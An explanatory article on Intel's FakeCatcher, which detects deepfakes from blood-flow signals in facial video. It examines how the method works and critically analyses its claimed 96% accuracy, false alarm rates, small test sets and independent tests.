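# Intel FakeCatcher: detecting deepfakes by blood flow, and tests of its accuracy

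## What Intel launched and how it reads blood flow in a face

FakeCatcher is software that labels a video of a person as real or as a deepfake, which is a video in which AI has replaced, altered or generated a person's face or speech. Most deepfake detectors search for flaws that the AI left in the picture, but FakeCatcher searches for the faint colour change that a camera picks up in real skin with every heartbeat. Its inventors expected generated skin to lack this change.

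Intel launched FakeCatcher as a product on 14 November 2022. It gave the detector's accuracy as 96%, meaning the share of all test videos, real and fake, that it labels correctly. Intel did not name the test behind that figure, though it matches a result in the inventors' own research paper. The company also called the platform the world's first real-time deepfake detector, with results "in milliseconds". The software runs on a server and people use it through a web page. Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable processors can run up to 72 detection streams at once, and Intel devoted more of the announcement to those processors, and to the software libraries that speed up work on them, than to blood flow. It suggested that social media platforms could stop harmful deepfakes at upload, that news organisations could avoid spreading manipulated footage, and that nonprofits could make detection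 available to everyone else.

Intel's first version of the announcement, preserved in TechPowerUp's *Intel Introduces Real-Time Deepfake Detector* (2022), described the company as "developing" FakeCatcher. A day later Intel changed the verb to "productized" and added a note about the collaboration behind the detector. The research is older than the product, and much of it came from a university. İlke Demir, a research scientist at Intel, designed FakeCatcher with Umur Ciftci, then a doctoral student at Binghamton University in New York. Ciftci worked under Lijun Yin, whose laboratory films faces with 18 cameras while a chest strap records heart rate and breathing, according to Binghamton University's *Best way to detect 'deepfake' videos?*. In ITPro's *How Intel's FakeCatcher hopes to eradicate real-time deepfakes*, Demir said the idea came from looking for something trustworthy in real videos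 and then finding an MIT paper on blood flow. Ciftci, Demir and Yin set out the method in *FakeCatcher* (2019), which a leading computer vision journal published in July 2020. *PulseGuard* (2026) credits it with pioneering the use of pulse signals in deepfake forensics.

That paper describes a model in detail, including the size of its images. The best evidence about the product is what Demir told reporters. In launch week, Demir told VentureBeat, for *Intel unveils real-time deepfake detector, claims 96% accuracy rate*, that the system collects pulse signals from 32 places on the face, turns them into maps and feeds the maps to a neural network. This is close enough to the published model to make the paper a reasonable guide to how the product works. The paper is a much weaker guide to how well the product performs, because Intel may have retrained the network on other videos or changed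 the threshold for labeling a video fake.

### The pulse in an ordinary video

A face swap, the best-known sort of deepfake, puts one person's face on another person's filmed performance. In the design that Ciftci and colleagues outline, an encoder network compresses a picture of a face into a short code, and a decoder network redraws the face from that code. Both people share the encoder, so the code captures general features such as pose and expression. Each person has a separate decoder, which learns what that person looks like. To make the fake, the forger runs footage of person A, called the driver video, through the encoder, redraws every frame with person B's decoder, and pastes the result back into the footage, which then shows B's face making A's movements.

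To make a lip-synced fake, a forger takes real video of a person and alters only the mouth and the voice, so much of the skin in the fake is original footage. Some newer generators instead animate a single photograph to fit a soundtrack.

Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the vessels of the face, so the skin reflects slightly less light, then recovers between beats. Measuring the pulse from this change is called photoplethysmography (PPG), and the clip that a nurse puts on a patient's fingertip works the same way. Intel said at the launch that "our veins change color", which is imprecise because the main change is in how much blood the light passes through.

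Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson (2008), in *Remote plethysmographic imaging using ambient light*, showed that the measurement can be made without skin contact or special lamps, a technique called remote PPG, or rPPG. They filmed volunteers who held still a metre or two from a camera on a tripod, mostly in daylight and ordinary fluorescent light. The cameras cost under $200 and recorded 15 or 30 frames per second. They averaged the pixel values over a patch of skin in each frame, then tracked that average over time. A single pixel also carries the pulse, but camera noise swamps it. Averaging suppresses the noise, which differs from pixel to pixel, and preserves the pulse the pixels share. Green light carried the strongest signal, because haemoglobin absorbs strongly in the green and yellow. In one volunteer who had just done 50 knee bends, the oscillation in the forehead slowed over the next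 two minutes from 1.7 to 1.1 cycles per second, or from 102 to 66 beats per minute.

Ciftci and colleagues compare this signal to the special mark on a genuine banknote, which a counterfeiter cannot copy without knowing how the mint made it. A fake would lose the signal because a generator learns to produce frames that look right, and the colour change is too small to see. Ordinary training does not reward the generator for making both cheeks darken in step, or for keeping the rhythm steady from one second to the next. Because a single heart drives the colour changes across a real face, the inventors expected real videos to show agreement across the face and over time, and expected fakes to lack both.

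Demir has also made a stronger claim, telling Binghamton University that in deepfakes "there is no pulse information". The method does not require deepfakes to lack a pulse. Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, reports that face swaps can inherit a pulse from the driver video and that detectors of this kind may not be reading a pulse at all.

### From pixels to a verdict

Ciftci and colleagues first compared real clips with fake versions of them to see which had more coherent signals across the face. The best measure of coherence identified the real clip in 99.39% of pairs. Someone checking a suspicious video has only that one video to judge. This is harder because lighting, movement and compression also affect the signals, so coherence that is low for one clip may be normal for another. When the researchers gave a classifier much the same measure for one clip at a time, accuracy fell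 to 68.93%.

They first tried to fix this by taking more measurements. They extracted signals from both cheeks and the middle of the face, then computed hand-designed features (how regular the signal is, how much it jumps between frames, how well the regions match). They gave these features to a support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary between two classes. The best version used 108 features and labelled 82.55% of videos correctly on FaceForensics, a benchmark dataset of real and fake clips.

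The classifier produced more false alarms (real footage labelled fake) than missed fakes. The real segments it mislabelled contained camera movement, head motion or uneven light, which disrupt the pulse signal and make a real face look fake to the classifier. These disturbances tend to affect one part of the face at a time, so the researchers decided to sample many more parts, expecting most of them to still agree. That would have required an unmanageable number of hand-built features, so they switched to a neural network that could find its own.

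The resulting model first finds the face and its landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It keeps the middle region of the face, which is least affected when the head turns. That region is irregular and changes shape as the person moves, so the model divides it into triangles (using Delaunay triangulation, a standard way of joining up points) and maps them onto a fixed rectangle. Each point of the rectangle should correspond to the same spot on the face in every frame, since otherwise a change of colour might only mean that a nostril had moved into view. The model then cuts the rectangle into 32 equal parts.

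From each part it extracts a chrominance signal, a mixture of red, green and blue that cancels most changes in lighting. Harraq gives the recipe in compact form. Divide each colour channel by its own average over time, so that R, G and B all hover around 1, and compute

X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

The signal is X − αY, where α is the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y. If a passing cloud lowers all three channels by 1%, X and Y both fall by 0.01, and with α close to 1 the subtraction removes the change. A pulse moves green more than the other two channels. In the extreme case where only green falls by 1%, X rises by 0.02 and Y falls by 0.01, so subtracting αY makes the rise larger. The method works less well when the colour of the light changes along with its brightness.

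The model does this for a segment of 128 frames and rescales the values to the 0 to 255 range of an ordinary greyscale image. Stacking the 32 signals gives the PPG map, an image with one row for each part of the face and one column for each frame. The map shows vertical stripes when all the parts brighten and darken together, and the stripes break up when they don't. Neural networks are good at classifying image texture, so they can use the map to assess blood flow.

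The network is small. It has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the map and learn which local patterns matter, with pooling steps between them that shrink the image. Two ordinary layers at the end reduce the result to one number, the probability that the segment is fake. Ciftci and colleagues argue that the detector's accuracy comes from the maps and not the network. On a smaller collection of 142 videos from the internet, the same kind of network labelled 87.62% of segments correctly from PPG maps, against 54.56% of images when given cropped faces and 46.89% when given whole frames. The last two results are close to chance, probably because the network had too few examples to learn anything from raw pictures. The comparison shows that the maps make the task far easier, but not that the network learned to use the blood flow signal in them.

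Maps of the signals alone brought video accuracy on FaceForensics to 90.66%. The last addition was each part's frequency spectrum, which shows how much the signal varies at each frequency. A steady pulse of 72 beats per minute should appear as a peak at 1.2 cycles per second, and in a real face the peak should be in the same place in all 32 spectra. A filter that covers only a few neighbouring frames could easily miss such a slow rhythm, but the spectrum shows it directly. Adding 32 rows of spectra to the 32 rows of signals doubled the map to 128 by 64 and raised the model's accuracy to 96%.

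| Version of the published model | Segments labelled correctly | Videos labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector method on hand-built features | 77.50% | 82.55% |
| Network on plain PPG maps | 88.97% | 90.66% |
| Network on PPG maps with spectra | 94.26% | 96% |

Each of the two changes roughly halved the share of wrong verdicts. In every version, the video score is also higher than the segment score because the model's final step combines the probabilities of all the segments into one verdict. The other segments can outweigh one where the person turned away or the light flickered, and segments classified with high confidence count for more than uncertain ones.

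This is also relevant to the choice of 128-frame segments. Longer segments did better in the paired test, where 300 frames gave the best result, but the advantage disappeared for single videos. A longer segment collects more disturbances and leaves fewer segment results to count in the vote. With 180 frames, the final network's accuracy on FaceForensics fell to 93.33%.

### No heart rate required

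The model does not compute heart rate at any point in this procedure. Programs that measure heart rate have to clean the signal heavily, removing anything that does not look like a plausible pulse. Ciftci and colleagues deliberately left out some of those cleaning steps, because the noise they remove may include traces of the deepfake generator. They needed the signals only to compare them with one another. 128 frames are also too few to measure heart rate well. At 30 frames per second they cover about five beats, and a plain spectrum of that segment cannot separate two pulse rates that differ by less than about 14 beats per minute.

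Demir also said in an Intel podcast that reading an exact heart rate off a video is "not really possible", because the camera, the lighting or a shadow passing the window may all affect the signal. Verkruysse and colleagues did read heart rates off video, but from people who were keeping still. Demir said FakeCatcher relies instead on real people having PPG signals that are consistent across their faces. In the same podcast, Demir also summed up the method as "looking at your heart rate basically", a simpler description that has probably misled some listeners.

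Because the detector outputs a probability that a map looks fake, rather than a heart rate, its result cannot be checked against a chest strap. The inventors' own tests also suggest that the useful information is not confined to the pulse. They repeated the paired test with one band of frequencies at a time. The band from 1.05 to 3.04 cycles per second, which covers ordinary heart rates, separated 88.51% of pairs, while frequencies above 4.68 cycles per second (281 beats per minute) separated 94.92%. Some of the signal at those higher frequencies could come from a real pulse, because a pulse wave is not a smooth sine curve and has overtones at multiples of the heart rate. Still, it is odd for a pulse detector to do better without the pulse's main frequency. Ciftci and colleagues concluded that the generator's traces are not concentrated in any one band, and kept all the frequencies.

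### What "milliseconds" can mean

The published model needs 128 frames to score a segment, which takes about 4.3 seconds at 30 frames per second and a little over 5 at 25. Demir told ITPro that the product analyses the face every 64 or 128 frames, and the shorter setting would reduce the wait to 2.1 seconds at 30 frames per second. "Milliseconds" can therefore describe only the computing time between the arrival of the last frame and the score. A viewer of a live call would wait seconds for the first score. After that, software could update the score more often by dropping the oldest frame whenever a new one arrives, but each score would still use the last few seconds of footage.

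The difference hardly matters for most of the uses that Intel proposed. A platform that screens uploads already has the whole file, so computing speed matters most, along with the capacity to process 72 streams at once. Intel compared FakeCatcher with detection apps that require an upload and then hours of waiting, and a few seconds is effectively real time by comparison. It is harder to say whether FakeCatcher was the world's first real-time detector, because Intel's announcement did not compare it with any named rival.

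Very short fakes are more of a problem. The BBC's *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos* gives the example of a two-second clip in a campaign advert. At 30 frames per second, the clip would have 60 frames, fewer than even the shorter segment, so any segment containing it would also contain other footage.

### The eyes

The BBC, which visited Intel in July 2023, reported that FakeCatcher looks at eye movement as well as blood flow. When a person looks at something, both eyes point towards the same spot, but in deepfakes, Demir told the BBC, "it's like googly eyes, they are divergent".

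The published FakeCatcher model has no such check. The gaze work belongs to a separate detector by the same two inventors. In *Where Do Deep Fakes Look?*, Demir and Çiftçi (2021) extend a line from each pupil in the direction of gaze and compute where in space the two lines meet, or by how much they miss. They add the size and colour of the irises and pupils, track all of this over time, and train a network on the result. The detector does not need visible skin, so heavy make-up or poor light should matter less. On its own, it reached 92.48% accuracy on FaceForensics++, the successor to FaceForensics, and 80% on the inventors' collection of internet videos.

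At the launch, gaze detection was still a separate project. VentureBeat quoted Demir listing it among other detectors that the team was developing and hoped to combine one day. SoS-VO's *Detection Stays One Step Ahead of Deepfakes—for Now* likewise describes the platform as starting with FakeCatcher and adding other methods later. Intel may have added the gaze check in the eight months before the BBC's test, or the BBC may have mistaken two of Demir's projects for one. If Intel did add it, the BBC tested a system that the FakeCatcher paper does not describe, and the 96% figure from the launch does not measure that system's accuracy.

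## What the 96% figure measured

Intel announced the 96% figure without naming a dataset, but it almost certainly comes from FaceForensics. On the web page where they share their own test videos, FakeCatcher's inventors, Ciftci and colleagues, give 96% for an existing dataset and 91.07% for videos they had collected online. Intel announced only the higher figure, and Demir was still quoting it to Computer Vision News (2023) three years after a journal published the paper.

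The 96% figure may not describe the product's accuracy even if Intel kept the published network unchanged, because the product can also work with 64-frame segments. Ciftci and colleagues report no accuracy for the final network on segments of that length.

### One program's fakes

FaceForensics contains about a thousand real videos and a fake version of each, made with a single program, Face2Face. The program reconstructs the face in a video and makes it copy the expressions of someone in a second video, rather than putting one person's face on another. The 96% is therefore the model's accuracy at detecting Face2Face fakes after training on other Face2Face fakes. Ciftci and colleagues call FaceForensics "a clean dataset perfect for initial experiments", and they later tested the model on harder datasets.

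FaceForensics++ has 1,000 real videos from YouTube and four fakes of each, made by four different generators. The model scored 94.65% there. On Celeb-DF, a collection of face swaps of 59 celebrities, it scored 91.50%. The inventors' own collection has 142 videos, 32 minutes in all, which they gathered from news articles, other media and research presentations. The fakes come from various generators, and the videos differ in lighting, movement and compression. The model scored 91.07% on them, with more than twice as many wrong verdicts per hundred as on FaceForensics. In TechTarget's *Intel deepfake detector raises questions*, Intel said it had also tried the technology on fakes "in-the-wild" and found it mostly accurate, but the article gives no figure. Intel was probably referring to the inventors' collection.

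The 99.39% in the paper's abstract comes from the paired test, which is easier because both clips in a pair have much the same lighting and movement. The researchers developed their measure on the same 150 pairs, starting with simple statistics that got 65% right and trying others until they reached 99.39%. That measure picked correctly in 95.06% of pairs from the whole of FaceForensics and 83.55% of pairs from the internet videos.

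### Real videos that the model called fake

| Dataset | All videos labelled correctly | Real videos labelled correctly | Fakes labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics | 96% | 94.24% | 97.75% |
| FaceForensics++ | 94.65% | 88.25% | 96.25% |
| Celeb-DF | 91.50% | 76.40% | 99.41% |
| Inventors' internet videos | 91.07% | 85.26% | 96.89% |

On every dataset the published model did worse on real videos than on fakes. On Celeb-DF it called almost one real video in four fake, yet its overall accuracy there is slightly higher than on the internet videos, where it raised fewer false alarms. This happens because overall accuracy is a weighted average:

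accuracy = (share of real videos × accuracy on real videos) + (share of fakes × accuracy on fakes)

FaceForensics++ has four fakes for every real video, so the model's overall accuracy is 0.2 × 88.25% (real) + 0.8 × 96.25% (fake) = 94.65%. With equal numbers of real and fake videos, the same model would have scored 92.25%.

For Celeb-DF, Ciftci and colleagues used the dataset's own test list and published only percentages. Those percentages fit a list of 178 real videos and 340 fakes, with the model correctly labelling 136 of the real videos and 338 of the fakes. It would then have called 42 real videos fake and missed two fakes. A program that called every video fake would have scored 65.6% on this list. The full Celeb-DF collection has 6.34 fakes for every real video. At that ratio, the model's error rates would give an accuracy of 96.3%, so a detector can match Intel's 96% figure while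 mislabelling nearly a quarter of real videos.

The inventors think the lopsided data made the false alarms on Celeb-DF worse. A network trained on about six fakes for each real video can do well by favouring the label "fake". Training on equal numbers, or requiring a higher score before calling a video fake, might fix some of this, but the model would miss more fakes. The internet collection has roughly equal numbers of each, yet the model still labelled about 15% of its real videos fake. The inventors attribute this to the same disturbances that affected their earlier classifier. They consider the false alarms tolerable in a monitoring system if people check the flagged videos and there are not too many to check.

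Celeb-DF's training and test sets also overlap, a problem the inventors do not discuss. Harraq found that every fake in the official test list shows someone who also appears in the training videos, and that 90% of the real test videos had been used to make training fakes. In Harraq's experiments with other detectors on the dataset's successor, removing one kind of overlap lowered the scores and removing another kind raised them, so it is hard to know whether 91.50% is too high or too low.

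### Unfamiliar generators and unfamiliar videos

Ciftci and colleagues claim that the method works regardless of which generator made the fake. To test this, they left the fakes from one of the four generators out of the FaceForensics++ training set, then tested the trained model on 400 real videos and 400 fakes from that generator. It scored 96.25% on FaceSwap, 95.25% on Face2Face and 93.75% on the face-swap program called Deepfakes. These scores are close to those it got when it had trained on the generator being tested, which for FaceSwap was 95.75%.

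NeuralTextures was the exception, at 81.25%. The model reached only 89.12% even when its training set included NeuralTextures fakes. *Exposing Deepfake with Pixel-wise AR and PPG Correlation from Faint Signals* (2021) describes another pulse-based detector with the same weakness. It scored 79.25% on NeuralTextures when the training set excluded that method, against 96.15% on FaceSwap. Both teams say that NeuralTextures works in a fundamentally different way. In this dataset it mainly redraws the mouth and leaves much of the skin as original footage, which may be why pulse-based detectors are less accurate on it.

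These tests changed the generator but kept the same pool of real videos. When Ciftci and colleagues changed the whole dataset, the results were much worse in one case. After training on FaceForensics, the model scored 67.61% on the internet videos, so about one verdict in three was wrong. Guessing would score about 50%. This is the best available estimate of how the model behind the 96% performs on video from other sources.

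Training on the internet videos and testing on FaceForensics gave 86.34% accuracy, although the internet collection is only about a twentieth the size of FaceForensics. Training on FaceForensics++ instead of FaceForensics raised accuracy on the internet videos from 67.61% to 84.51%. The inventors concluded that a varied training set is better than a large one from a single source, and these results support that conclusion. The accuracy of Intel's product on unfamiliar video therefore depends heavily on its training data, which Intel left out of its announcement.

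Two other transfer results may be less impressive than they look. The model scored 83.10% on FaceForensics++ after training on Celeb-DF, and 80.60% after training on the internet videos. If those tests used all of FaceForensics++, which has four fakes per real video, a program that called everything fake would have scored 80%. Ciftci and colleagues do not report separate scores for real and fake videos. Harraq found that detectors using the same kind of chrominance signal, trained on the successor to Celeb-DF, called over 99% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ fake. This gives some reason to suspect that FakeCatcher also mislabeled many real videos, but Harraq did not run FakeCatcher, so its false alarm rate in this test remains unknown.

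### Fifty-six test videos

The inventors trained on 60% of their internet videos and tested on the other 40%, about 56 videos. The 91.07% fits 51 correct verdicts out of 56. This count is inferred, but the other accuracies that Ciftci and colleagues list for different segment lengths on this collection support it, because they all fit whole numbers out of 56. The class percentages fit less well. With 28 videos of each kind, the nearest counts are 24 real videos (85.71%, against the published 85.26%) and 27 fakes (96.43%, against 96.89%).

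So small a test leaves a lot to luck. If the model's true accuracy on videos like these is p, its score on 56 of them will typically miss p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/56)

The 95% interval for the true accuracy, p, runs from roughly 81% to 96%. It contains every p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 91.07%. For p = 81%, the standard error is 5.2 points, and the observed score is 10.1 points away, just inside the limit of 10.3. For p = 96%, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the observed score is again just inside the limit. The interval accounts only for chance in which videos ended up in the test, and assumes that the 142 videos are typical of deepfakes online.

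The final network classified 48 of 56 videos correctly (85.71%) with 180-frame segments, and only three more with 128-frame segments. The inventors compared segment lengths by their accuracy on test videos, which may have slightly inflated the best length's score.

In the Egyptian Gazette's *Intel’s Ilke Demir sheds light on fight against deepfakes with FakeCatcher* (2023), Demir claimed that FakeCatcher beat the best of seven other leading detectors by more than 8%, a result from the same collection. The runner-up scored 82.22%, 8.85 points below the model's 91.07%. Four of the seven were general-purpose networks the inventors trained for the comparison, and the other three were versions of a single detector another team designed for fake face images. Most of the rivals' scores are consistent with a test of 45 videos, although the paper describes the same split between training and test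 videos for all the detectors. If the runner-up got 37 out of 45 right, two equally good detectors would show a gap this wide by chance about one time in five. Large networks also learn poorly from the 85 or so training videos the collection provided.

### Later tests by other researchers

All these results, and the fakes used to get them, date from 2020 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a test of FakeCatcher itself on newer fakes. The closest test is of a follow-up method by the same inventors, described in *How Do the Hearts of Deep Fakes Beat?* (2020). It uses similar maps with 64-frame segments and also identifies which generator made a fake. Intel's product may resemble this version, since it too can work with 64 frames. The inventors reported 97.29% accuracy on FaceForensics++, according to Biometric Update's *Are blood flow biometrics the answer to video deepfakes*.

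Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *FakeTransformer*, rebuilt FakeCatcher's sequel from its description and got lower scores. Trained and tested on one generator at a time, it reached 93% to 94.42% on three of the generators in FaceForensics++ but 77% on the fourth, NeuralTextures. Heavy compression cut its accuracy on the Deepfakes generator from 94.42% to 78.68%. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival detector and had little reason to get the best out of this one. Still, Xception, a standard image network that had scored only 75.55% on the inventors' internet videos, this time had roughly 1,600 training videos per generator and beat the pulse-based model on all four.

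Sun and colleagues also trained each of the five detectors on the Deepfakes videos and tested it on 200 videos from a separate Google dataset. Accuracy fell to 64% for the pulse-based model and 62.5% for Xception, while the best detector reached 68%. Looking for blood flow did little to prevent the drop in accuracy on a new dataset.

Detectors of many kinds have done worse on newer fakes. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) extends Celeb-DF to 22 forgery methods, and the 24 detectors it compares scored an average of 7.1 points of AUC lower on the new collection than on the old one. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video, so 100% (or 1) is perfect and 50% is guessing. The drop was far larger for DeepFakesON-Phys, another pulse-based detector. Its makers had reported an AUC of 0.999 on Celeb-DF face swaps, but in the tests for *PulseGuard*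 it reached only 0.576 on newer fakes that animate a single photograph. On fakes from one generator, SadTalker, it scored 0.384, meaning it usually rated the real videos as more likely to be fake.

Training on the newer fakes can reverse that result. Harraq trained a small network on a single chrominance signal from the face, the same type of signal that FakeCatcher takes from 32 places. The network reached an AUC of 0.998 on animated photographs but 0.504 on FaceForensics++.

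## The BBC test and what a verdict of "fake" is worth

The only published outside test of Intel's own product appears to be one by journalists. In July 2023, as shown in the BBC's *Real or fake?*, the broadcaster's North America technology reporter, James Clayton, tried FakeCatcher at Intel's offices in Silicon Valley on a dozen or so clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Some were real, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had made the others, mostly by lip-syncing. The BBC reported that FakeCatcher caught all but one of the fakes but also labelled several real clips fake.

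The published model makes the same kind of error, since it did worse on real videos than on fakes in every dataset. The BBC's article does not give the number of real clips or false alarms, so readers cannot work out an error rate. Exact counts would not have helped much with so few clips. If, for example, six were real and FakeCatcher flagged three, the 95% interval for its false alarm rate on clips like these would run from about 12% to 88%. Three or more false alarms in six would happen about one time in 22 if the true rate were 14.74%, as the inventors' paper implies for internet videos, and about one time in seven at the 23.6% that the model showed on Celeb-DF. In this invented example, the product did worse than the paper suggests it would, but chance could explain the difference.

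The good result on fakes is also hard to interpret without the counts, because a program that called every clip fake would have caught every fake.

### Where the fakes probably came from

The BBC does not name the collection it used. The best match is the MIT Media Lab's set of 32 clips of Trump and Biden, 16 of them fake, described in *The Presidential Deepfakes Dataset* (Sankaranarayanan, Groh and colleagues, 2021). To make each fake, the researchers took YouTube footage of one of the presidents facing the camera, had a voice actor read an invented statement, and used a program called Wav2Lip to change the mouth movements to fit the new soundtrack. The people, institution and technique all fit the BBC's description, though MIT researchers may have made other fakes that fit it too.

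If this is the right collection, FakeCatcher had little data to analyze. Each clip lasts 15 to 30 seconds at 30 frames per second, which gives the published model three to seven full segments to combine into a verdict. The resolution is 854 by 480 pixels, and the BBC noted that blood flow is harder to detect in more pixelated video. The real clips in the collection have the same format, but the BBC does not say whether its real clips came from there.

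It would also be a little surprising that FakeCatcher caught nearly all of these fakes, because most of the skin in a lip-synced clip is original footage and should still carry whatever pulse the camera recorded. FakeCatcher may have detected a mismatch between the redrawn mouth and the rest of the face, or traces of Wav2Lip unrelated to blood flow. It may also have tended to label any clip of this quality fake, which would explain the false alarms as well.

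Another detector made the opposite kind of error on this collection. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the model that beat 2,115 others to win the Deepfake Detection Challenge. It labelled 69% of the clips correctly, catching only 9 of the 16 fakes and flagging 3 of the 16 real clips as fake. It caught 7 of the 8 Biden fakes but only 2 of the 8 Trump fakes. In a test of a dozen clips, a detector's score could depend heavily on which president appears more often.

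### Groh's criticism and Intel's "wild" test

The BBC took its results to Matt Groh, a deepfakes researcher at Northwestern University who co-wrote the paper on the MIT collection. He did not dispute the statistics from Intel's initial evaluation, but doubted "whether the stats are relevant to real world contexts". Groh and other researchers wanted someone independent to analyse the system, because Intel had set its own test.

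Intel told the BBC that its testing had been rigorous and included a "wild" test, on which FakeCatcher scored 91%. According to the BBC, this test used 140 fake videos and their real counterparts, which would make about 280 videos. The 91% is almost certainly the inventors' 91.07%, but their collection has only 142 videos in all. It is more likely that someone confused the total with the number of fakes than that Intel had built a larger collection by 2023 and happened to get the same score.

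When the inventors could not find the original footage behind a fake, they used a similar real video as its "real counterpart", such as a genuine award speech to go with a fake one. This was reasonable and made the test harder, but it does not address Groh's objection, because the inventors were still testing their own model on videos they had chosen.

### Demir's defence of false alarms

When the BBC brought up the false alarms, Demir replied that verifying a video as fake and warning that it may be fake are "weighted differently". The BBC took this to mean that the system is deliberately designed to flag some real videos in order to avoid missing fakes. Ciftci and colleagues had already argued that this trade-off is acceptable if human reviewers can keep up with the flagged videos, and on that basis they considered the model a good candidate for production use.

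Whether the checkers can keep up depends mostly on the base rate, meaning the share of fakes among the videos that the detector is given. On the inventors' internet videos the published model caught 96.89% of fakes and flagged 14.74% of real videos. If it performed equally well on 10,000 clips of which 1% are fake, it would flag 97 of the 100 fakes and 1,459 of the 9,900 real clips. Only about 6% of its flags would be right. In general,

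share of flags that are right = (b × 0.9689) / (b × 0.9689 + (1 − b) × 0.1474)

where b is the base rate.

| Fakes among 10,000 clips | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,473 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 97 | 1,459 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 969 | 1,327 | 42% |
| 5,000 | 4,845 | 737 | 87% |

Working in odds gives the same answers faster. A flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 0.9689/0.1474, or about 6.6, so odds of 1 to 99 before the test become 6.6 to 99 after it, and even odds become 6.6 to 1. A verdict of "real" is stronger evidence, because it divides the odds of a fake by about 27.

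The false alarm rate in this calculation is uncertain because it comes from only about 28 real videos, of which the model flagged about four. The 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 33%. If 1% of videos are fake, between 3% and 20% of flags would be correct. Using the rates from FaceForensics, the dataset behind Intel's 96% figure, raises that share only to about 15%. None of these rates was measured on Intel's product.

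The rows with few fakes apply best to social media platforms, the first users Intel proposed, because most uploads are presumably real. At a base rate of 1%, a platform would have to review 1,556 flags for every 10,000 clips, which is about 52 hours of work at two minutes a clip. Blocking flagged uploads automatically would avoid this work, but about 15 of every 16 blocked clips would be real. Demir's defence assumes that a flag is only a warning, so it doesn't cover automatic blocking. For half the flags to be right at this base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%.

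The defence works better for a news organisation, another of Intel's proposed users. Journalists tend to check clips that already look suspicious, so the share of fakes among them may be much closer to one half. About seven flags in eight would then be right, and a newsroom has few enough clips to investigate each one. The error rates might be worse, though, since clips that reach a newsroom through social media are often short and heavily compressed. Intel's third suggestion, that nonprofits could offer detection to everyone, probably falls in between, depending on what people submit.

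Calling false alarms "cautious" also understates the harm they do in a newsroom. WITNESS, an organisation that connects fact-checkers with forensic experts, has handled cases in which someone dismissed genuine footage as AI-generated. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) describes one in which a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana called a video of his own speech a deepfake. The experts concluded that the video was authentic but had difficulty producing evidence, because showing that nobody manipulated a video is harder than finding a manipulation. A false alarm from a detector advertised as 96% accurate would have supported the candidate's denial.

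A human checker can at least use sound, which FakeCatcher does not analyse. The BBC found that the system flagged some clips as fake that seemed fairly obviously real from the voice. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 participants. It found no statistically significant effect of the base rate of fabricated speeches on how well people told them from real ones. This is mildly encouraging for human review, where most flagged clips may be real, although the participants were not moderators working through a long queue. The voice is becoming a weaker clue, however. People found the same deepfakes harder to spot when a text-to-speech program supplied the voice instead of an actor.

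### What happened to FakeCatcher

No independent audit of FakeCatcher appears to have followed the BBC's test. Intel continued to promote the system, and its marketing page *Certified Human*, which was online in May 2024, repeated the 96% figure and used FakeCatcher to advertise Xeon processors. The page listed gaze detection as another project of Demir's team, which makes it somewhat more likely that the BBC was wrong to describe eye movement as part of FakeCatcher.

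It is unclear whether customers can still get FakeCatcher. Intel has kept the launch announcement online but does not appear to have said publicly that it has withdrawn the system or released a new version.

Demir has left Intel. ORNL's *Speaker Bio*, written for a keynote at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists Demir as previously at Intel Labs and now founder and chief executive of Cauth AI, which builds "responsible AI platforms for the future of content". The biography gives no date or reason for the move. In the keynote, on faked satellite images, Demir argues for combining detection with watermarks and with records of where an image came from.

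### How other detectors have done in outside tests

Researchers have tested several of FakeCatcher's commercial competitors in the way Groh asked for. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used 173 political videos that circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025. The videos came from Purdue University researchers' database of political deepfakes, cruder edits and genuine footage that people have called fake. Ten professional annotators judged each video, and experts on political deepfakes rechecked those on which the annotators did not largely agree. In September 2025 the team ran three commercial video detectors as an ordinary customer would, without adjusting them.

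| Detector | Accuracy | Fakes missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 77.27% | 10.53% | 44.74% |
| AI or Not | 75.14% | 17.02% | 59.42% |
| Hive Moderation | 44.51% | 65.96% | 77.98% |
| Calling every video fake | 81.50% | 0% | 50% |

All three were less accurate than a program that calls everything fake, partly because most of the videos were fakes. The percentages fit a set of 141 fakes and 32 real videos, on which AI or Not missed 24 fakes and flagged 19 real videos, while Hive missed 93 and flagged 3. Lin and colleagues describe Hive as prone to calling real videos fake, but their figures show that it more often called fakes real.

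Hive had the lowest accuracy of the three detectors but the highest AUC, which means it was the best at giving fakes higher scores than real videos. Its threshold for calling a video fake was too high for this collection. A company that lowers its threshold will miss fewer fakes but raise more false alarms, and Demir's defence is in effect that Intel set its threshold low. The BBC's result is consistent with that, but also with a detector that separates real videos from fakes poorly at any threshold, and a handful of verdicts is too few to tell which explanation is right.

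General-purpose chatbots did surprisingly well. GPT-5, then OpenAI's current model, reached an AUC of 85.28% on the videos, higher than any of the specialised detectors, though it missed 36.88% of the fakes. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots benefit from searching online. If so, a chatbot could recognise a well-known fake from news coverage, but this would not help with a video nobody has written about yet.

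Tests on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a larger collection of fakes from social media, gave similar results. Open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). According to anlen and Wojciak, the open-source models improved significantly after retraining on fakes of the same kind.

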